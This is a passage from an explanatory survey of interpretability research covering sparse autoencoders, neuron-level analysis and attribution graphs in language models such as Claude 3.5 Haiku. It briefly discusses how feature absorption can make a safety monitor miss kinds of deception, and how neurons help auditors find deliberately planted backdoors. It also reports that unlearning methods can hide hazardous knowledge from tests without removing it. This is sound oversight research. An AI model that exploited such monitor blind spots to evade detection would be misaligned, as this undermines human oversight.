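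Shi and colleagues describe a test of this by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who used artificial data that form two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Two latents should be enough, one per cluster, but a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best two-latent dictionary over a wide range of penalties. More latents can therefore lower the loss without corresponding to more features.

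Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four entries for each. Many of the original latents therefore seem to be combinations of more basic parts, though nobody has shown that the model uses those parts.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "the word 'short'" have orthogonal unit directions $u$ and $v$. The word "short" has both properties, so its activation is $u+v$. With one latent per feature, the penalty for this word is 2 (for $\lambda=1$). The SAE can instead learn $u+v$ as the direction of the "short" latent and switch off the "starts with S" latent for this word. The reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty falls to $\|u+v\| \approx 1.41$.

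Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. One latent identified words beginning with S well but did not activate on "short", while a latent for that word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the logit of the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size. These rates apply to a single spelling task and depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand.

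Absorption would be a serious problem for a safety monitor. A latent for deception might activate only on texts that match its description and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent. Matryoshka SAEs reduce the problem by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, so its general latents must also cover the cases that specialised latents would otherwise handle. In one comparison, Matryoshka SAEs cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less variance.

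*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a more basic problem, using a hypothetical model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute, such as size or furriness. Some circuits read the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants, and others read the "size" direction. Each activation can be written as a sum of animal directions or as a sum of attribute directions, but adding the two sums counts everything twice. A dictionary of animals makes the circuits that read size look hopelessly complicated, because they connect to every animal, and a dictionary of attributes does the same to the circuits that recall facts about elephants. One reply objects that only the attributes are real features, since "elephant" is just a fixed combination of them. Bushnaq answers that the combination still matters if some circuits read it directly. It is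 not known how often circuits in language models do this.

### Different latents from different seeds

Training begins with random weights, and a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. The size of the effect varies between studies. Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a similar direction in the second (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

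Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) examined which latents reappear. According to Shi and colleagues, the stable ones carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. But together they occupied similar subspaces in every run, like different sets of axes for the same plane. Similarly, in the earlier example, $w_1$ and $w_2$ gave the same activations as $w_1+w_2$ and $w_1-w_2$. The information in such a subspace may be real even if the description of each latent depends on the seed.

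### The unexplained error

If an SAE explains 65% of the variance in a model's activations, the missing 35% can still affect the model's predictions. One way to test this is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Bushnaq estimates that the resulting predictions are usually only as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. These are rough estimates from scaling laws for a single SAE at one layer, and studying circuits may require several SAEs at once.

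Papers often report a more flattering number, "loss recovered". Suppose a model has a loss of 2, a loss of 3 with the SAE, and a loss of 13 when zeros replace the activation. The SAE has then recovered

$$\frac{13-3}{13-2} = 91\%$$

of the loss. But zeros destroy nearly everything the model does, so this is an easy standard to meet, and an increase from 2 to 3 is a large loss of ability.

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as $0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$, where $F$ is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The formula's lower limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation, and other methods might do better. A linear function of the original activation can partly predict the error, so the error isn't pure noise.

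Variance is also a poor guide to how much a direction affects the model's output. In one model, the direction with the highest variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token. Dan Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the region around this direction, while an SAE they trained to preserve the model's output and its activations in later layers used two.

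### Random baselines

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can also produce interpretable latents from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Interpretable latents may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned, as with the successful probes on untrained networks described earlier.

Tests that require computation do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the trained chess network mentioned earlier, the best dictionaries scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries from a version with random weights. Linear probes scored higher on the trained network, so the SAEs missed some of the board information in its activations.

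In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. In one version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table compares this version with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
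| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a description when a latent is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and no others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second and third tests. The authors conclude that these tests can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. That conclusion is sound, but the restricted SAE can still learn a great deal about the model. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. This is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

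Completely fixed random directions are a stricter control. With them, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, but in one setting they matched the ordinary SAE at detecting a concept with one latent (both scored 0.70). With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept by chance. Training still adjusted the encoder, so this control wasn't entirely random.

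Korznikov and colleagues also created data from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and three other types of SAE found 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common features. This is a crowded setting, since the earlier formula for sparse optimisation implies that reading 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 200 dimensions. Even so, the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data well while getting almost all the directions wrong.

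Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on other tasks. Makelov and colleagues used SAEs to control which name GPT-2 small chooses in the indirect-object task, and dictionaries with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that latents from Gemma 2 9B, weighted by how rare they are, helped match mathematical statements across proof languages. A random dictionary with the same size, sparsity and weighting did worse than the plain activations on every task. But without the rarity weighting, the learned latents helped little or not at all.

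### SAEs against probes

For a concept that researchers can name, a simple probe usually works better than an SAE. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in four situations that should favour them: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. As Shi and colleagues report, probes built on SAE latents did better on some datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression on the plain activations in all four situations. Adding SAE probes to a collection of other methods didn't reliably improve results. Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks that year, and the AxBench comparison described earlier was also unfavourable to SAEs.

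Defenders of SAEs reply that this comparison is the wrong test, because an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had thought of, while a probe can only detect a concept someone chose in advance. The programming-error latent in Claude is an example, since few people would have thought to train a probe for mistakes in three programming languages at once.

The best measured support comes from an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025). They trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which gender always matched the profession, so the classifier could rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents in Pythia 70M that most influenced the classifier's answers and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24% to 76%. Removing the same number of random latents had no effect. The researchers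 didn't need biographies in which gender didn't match the profession, which a probe would need to separate the two. But the person knew what kind of problem to look for, and in Gemma 2 2B the lowest group accuracy reached only 50% without retraining the classifier. Nobody has yet measured how often SAEs reveal something important that researchers didn't already suspect.

### What interpretable latents say about superposition

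SAEs came from the superposition hypothesis, so people often take their success as evidence for it. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argues that enforcing sparsity gives more interpretable directions than principal component analysis, which can find no more directions than there are dimensions. A reply points out that each latent explains only a tiny part of what the model does, so SAEs may not be better than principal component analysis for explaining as much of the model as possible.

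Sparse features don't have to be in superposition. Even for the two rotated features in the earlier example, an SAE could find latents that are easier to interpret than the neurons, so finding such latents doesn't by itself show superposition. The same objection applies to the finding in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) that SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B separate concepts better than the individual coordinates of the model's activations.

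The size of a dictionary isn't evidence either, because researchers choose it in advance, and the two-cluster example shows that 1,000 latents can describe two features. A good reconstruction isn't evidence, because a method that doesn't add features together can also produce one. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that replacing each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs, though less than better ones.

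We would expect to see interpretable latents if superposition exists, so they are weak evidence for it. A count of accurately readable features in one layer that exceeds the layer's number of dimensions would be stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues found no such count for a middle layer of a language model.

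## Surveys of individual neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought they couldn't interpret a model's own neurons. In 2026, several groups went back to the neurons and found them much easier to understand than expected. Their results also reopened the question of whether MLP neurons are in superposition at all.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Two results from 2023 did much to discourage the study of neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project on automatic explanations found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

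Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons.

Some of the early evidence was more encouraging. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search of seven models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that predict any of more than 100 features. Early layers seemed to represent many features in superposition, but some neurons in the middle layers each seemed dedicated to a single feature of the context.

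### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the first large result in favour of neurons by correcting how earlier studies had compared them with SAE latents. According to Arora, Wu and colleagues, those studies had used the outputs of MLP blocks instead of the activations of the neurons inside them.

Most current models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers from the residual stream $x$ and multiply them:

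$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first factor works as a gate, because it is close to zero when $g\cdot x$ is strongly negative. When the gate is open, the second factor determines the sign of the activation $a$. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its column of the down-projection, the last matrix in the MLP block. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often study these two "poles" separately.

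Before the MLP's down-projection, an active neuron is a single nonzero number. The down-projection spreads its contribution over nearly all the coordinates of the residual stream (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), so a circuit whose nodes are MLP output coordinates may need thousands of nodes to include one neuron's contribution. Unlike neurons, these coordinates also have no particular meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs.

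Arora and colleagues measured this on subject–verb agreement. The model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has", and the score is the logit difference between the two. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages on 40 other pairs. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove nearly all of the logit difference. Attention ran normally in both tests.

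With integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two activations, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by switching to RelP, an attribution method that replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in the SiLU as constants, then computes gradients as usual.

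RelP can attribute a SiLU's output to its input even where the function's slope is zero. At $z=-1.28$, the SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28, so an ordinary gradient attributes none of the output to the input. RelP treats the SiLU's sigmoid factor, 0.22, as a constant and uses it as the slope, so the attribution is $-1.28\times 0.22$, which equals the full −0.28.

RelP also corrects for the product of the two factors in a gated neuron. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient credits each with 6, or 12 in total. RelP therefore halves these gradients so that the credit adds up to the output. The whole calculation takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments.

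With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests, which matches the SAEs. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, while the SAE circuits could include the SAE's unexplained error as a node. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with integrated gradients gave similar results. But on a benchmark of circuits made from whole heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, RelP did no better than one version of plain attribution patching, and both had an average error of 0.08.

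Two hundred neurons can still have many connections. When the researchers pruned edges instead of neurons, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin without writing down the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same question in a different model in 2025, using cross-layer transcoders.

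RelP found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups by multiplying the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

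This is good evidence that some neurons carry readable intermediate steps. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, selected one steering factor for each group, and left the other 234 neurons out of their account. Some of the labels are also imprecise. For example, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'".

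### A second look at the car and the dogs

The idea of superposition entered the field through a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seems to spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah found this circuit in 2019, but Cammarata now thinks they misinterpreted it. They had assumed that the network stored the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses that combination. The circuit was also their only example, and Cammarata knows of no other published one.

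Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to architectural problems and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret, even though the network's size and training data stayed the same.

Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds of car. If lack of capacity causes superposition, the neurons of smaller networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

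This is the essay's best evidence against superposition, because the two explanations predict different results. It isn't conclusive, since the toy models described earlier can merge correlated features into one broader concept and still let unrelated ones overlap. Different kinds of car are correlated features that a network might merge.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

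Most of the remaining odd combinations come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron responds to expands from its original meaning during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such histories are plausible, and researchers can check them by following a neuron through training. Without that check, the idea is hard to refute, because a person who looks long enough can connect almost any two meanings.

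### Testing descriptions of neurons

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested these ideas more formally. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. This left the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons that the router had selected in each layer. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

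Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by looking at which earlier components activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". Two texts on unrelated topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

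AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any such simulation could restore.
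- **Synthesis.** Using the descriptions, models wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test, because most random passages have nothing to do with the description. An accuracy of 95% would also be too low for monitoring a rare event. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 100 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, about five out of six alarms are false. Simulation and synthesis are harder to pass with a vague description. Simulation is close to functional substitution (L4), but only for strong activations and one neuron at a time.

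### What neurons write

A neuron that fires in unrelated contexts may still do the same thing in all of them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron contributes "John" in response to both a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automatically generated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic therefore looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens (explained in a later section) to translate the output vectors into words.

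In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is more relevant to superposition than a readable list of the texts that activate a neuron. In the constructions of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron helps compute many unrelated features, and later layers average over many neurons to separate them. If language models worked this way, a neuron's output should usually push towards several unrelated concepts. However, a lens that translates vectors into words would presumably miss concepts that no word expresses.

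Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons from open models as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activated them and on their outputs. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They need no training of their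 own, so they are an attractive option when there are no labelled examples.

Neurons are also a natural unit for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, because the same neurons exist in both. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems, such as backdoors (unwanted behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off), and neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

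They also examined models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is poor evidence that a model no longer has it.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from only some of the neurons in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measures how many neurons must stay active at each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%.

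The share of neurons needed per token falls with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. The other families of dense models (those without experts) show a weaker form of the same trend.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
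|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The recount also changes Goodfire's own result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

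Expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted those tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in two other models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on token identity.

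These counts are compatible with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement. A circuit for the choice between "have" and "has" can ignore everything that affects both words equally, while the 286,000 neurons have to preserve the model's whole prediction. A full account of one token would still contain far too many neurons for a person to follow, even if each one were easy to read and correctly labeled. Arora and colleagues report the same limitation in their much smaller circuits and call for better ways to group neurons.

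The choice of test texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is useful if it predicts what a model will do in new situations, and that it should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. testingthewaters asks for tests on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and jailbreaks. This is reasonable because safety researchers care most about unusual behaviour. A neuron with a second, rarely used function could appear to have only one function on ordinary text and still affect what the model does in a jailbreak.

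### What would count against superposition

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also argues. Readable neurons don't refute it either.

Suppose one neuron responds to "Colorado" and another to "baseball". A text about Colorado produces the activations (1, 0), one about baseball produces (0, 1), and one about the Colorado Rockies, a baseball team, produces (1, 1). A later neuron can detect the team by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. The later layer therefore gets three features from two neurons, even though each of the two is easy to interpret. Whether the team counts as a separate feature or only as a combination depends on how "feature" is defined, which surveys of individual neurons can't settle.

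To refute superposition in an MLP layer, one would have to list all the features that later layers read from it and show that they don't outnumber the neurons, and nobody has such a list. The ablation by Tigges and colleagues is partial evidence against superposition, since it suggests that the many weak activations, which could carry additional features, contribute little to the average prediction. Evidence that the standard signs of superposition have other causes weakens the case for superposition but doesn't refute it.

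Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found one such cause. A neuron that fires for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river looks polysemantic, but it may simply detect the word "bank". They compared MLP activations for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. If $M$ is the average similarity of the activations for two words in context, their measure is

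$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both the same}}-M_{\text{both different}}}.$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. The value was positive in all nine models. In Llama 2 70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. In SAEs, 18% to 36% of the active latents also failed to distinguish the two meanings of a word.

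The effect may come largely from the model's input. The raw token embeddings of the tested models already give $R$ values between 0.71 and 0.88, and in GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 to 0.29 over the layers. Ait Hou and Hwa had proposed that a higher $R$ in the MLPs than in the embeddings would show that the effect isn't simply inherited, but these results don't meet that standard.

Correcting for word identity changed the classification of only 6.5% to 10.4% of the GPT-2 neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. The paper calls this a lower bound, but the correction leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained. It draws the suitably narrow conclusion that neurons detecting word forms may well be useful but shouldn't count as evidence of superposition.

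Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models at or near full capacity to store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions of the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The extra work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

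Hänni and colleagues show by construction that such computation is possible, but this doesn't establish whether training favors it, which is the question Linsefors addresses.

Linsefors also relies on a count from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents. VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than there are neurons. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares the number of computations with the number of neurons. But VPD may merge several computations into one subcomponent or miss some of them, which would make the count too low.

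If Linsefors is right, being able to interpret individual neurons still isn't enough to interpret the network. The direct connection between two neurons in different layers is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second neuron's input weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors can't all be orthogonal. Many pairs of neurons must therefore have nonzero connections that serve no purpose.

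Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that even a perfect set of features would have them, because the features would still interact through the narrow residual stream. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between learned features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A large weight between two well-understood components can thus suggest a circuit that the model never uses. Tracing the model's computation on a single prompt leaves out connections between components that aren't active on that prompt.

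## Tracing single answers through deployed models

Sparse dictionaries break an activation into units that people can often interpret, but they don't show how a model gets from one unit to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed a method for tracing these steps for one answer to one prompt, using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

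### A readable stand-in for the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the latents' strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

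Training works as for other sparse dictionaries, except that it adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers.

Circuits traced with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are shorter because each latent can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer, and ordinary transcoders need a new latent for each step. In one test, the prompt paired Zagreb with Croatia, and the model had to name Copenhagen's country. With ordinary transcoders, the traced path contained seven steps in a row through "Copenhagen" latents, which the CLT collapsed into latents in layer 1. The ordinary transcoders also showed what looked like "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing each other over several layers, and if the model really does this, the CLT hides it.

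A CLT also requires a lot of computing resources, because it needs a separate set of output vectors for every pair of layers. For a 26-layer model, it has about seven times as many weights as ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents.

The full replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of every MLP block. The largest version for the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents, agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of tests. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. Haiku's largest CLT had 30 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Barez and colleagues add that the agreement was measured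 on short texts and that measures other than the top token might give different results.

### From a prompt to a graph

A stand-in that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, the local replacement model, and draw the graph from that:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and normalisation factors. The replacement uses these stored values as constants.
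2. They add an error term wherever the CLT's output differs from the real MLP output. If the real value is 5.0 and the CLT gives 4.2, the term is 0.8. The replacement now reproduces every activation and logit exactly, though only for this prompt.
3. They compute the direct effect of each active latent, input token and error term on each later latent and on the output logits. These effects are the edges of the attribution graph.
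4. They remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
5. They read the remaining latents, label them and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step between two latents is the activation threshold. The edge from one latent to another is therefore the first latent's strength times a weight, as with ordinary transcoders. Here the weight adds up the latent's outputs to several layers and includes routes through attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" latent has strength 2 and its weight to a "Texas" latent is 1.5, so the edge is 3. If a "state" latent contributes 1 and an error term contributes 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is exactly 4.5, and "Texas" is active if this exceeds its threshold.

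Pruning also has to count indirect effects. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the example, "Dallas" provides 67% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" provides half of the input to the "Austin" logit and "Dallas" another 10% directly, the total influence of "Dallas" is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.67, or about 43%. For the whole graph, with $A$ standing for the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

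$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change a group of latents in the original model and measure the effect on other groups and on the output. The intervention holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer and keeps attention frozen. If latent A feeds B and B feeds C, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so a drop in B is weak evidence for the graph. It is more informative to check whether C and the answer change too.

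### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that it both infers that Dallas is in Texas and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, "capital" latents activate others that promote naming a capital, and both paths activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

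Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

They then replaced the intermediate step. They took the latents for California from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the "Texas" group in the original prompt and activated the "California" group, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though the latents for places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

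This is good causal evidence (L5), because a general disruption of the model wouldn't produce the right capital of the right state. It shows that the answer can depend on the intermediate state, but it doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through that route and how much came through the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme

For the second case, the team gave Haiku the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model writes one token at a time, the researchers expected it to select a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

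The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. At the line break, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The hypothesis was that the model picks candidate endings in advance and writes towards one of them.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" latents promote comparisons, which helps to explain the word "like" in the original line, and suppressing them led to a transition that suited "habit". Steering at other tokens did not change the final word.

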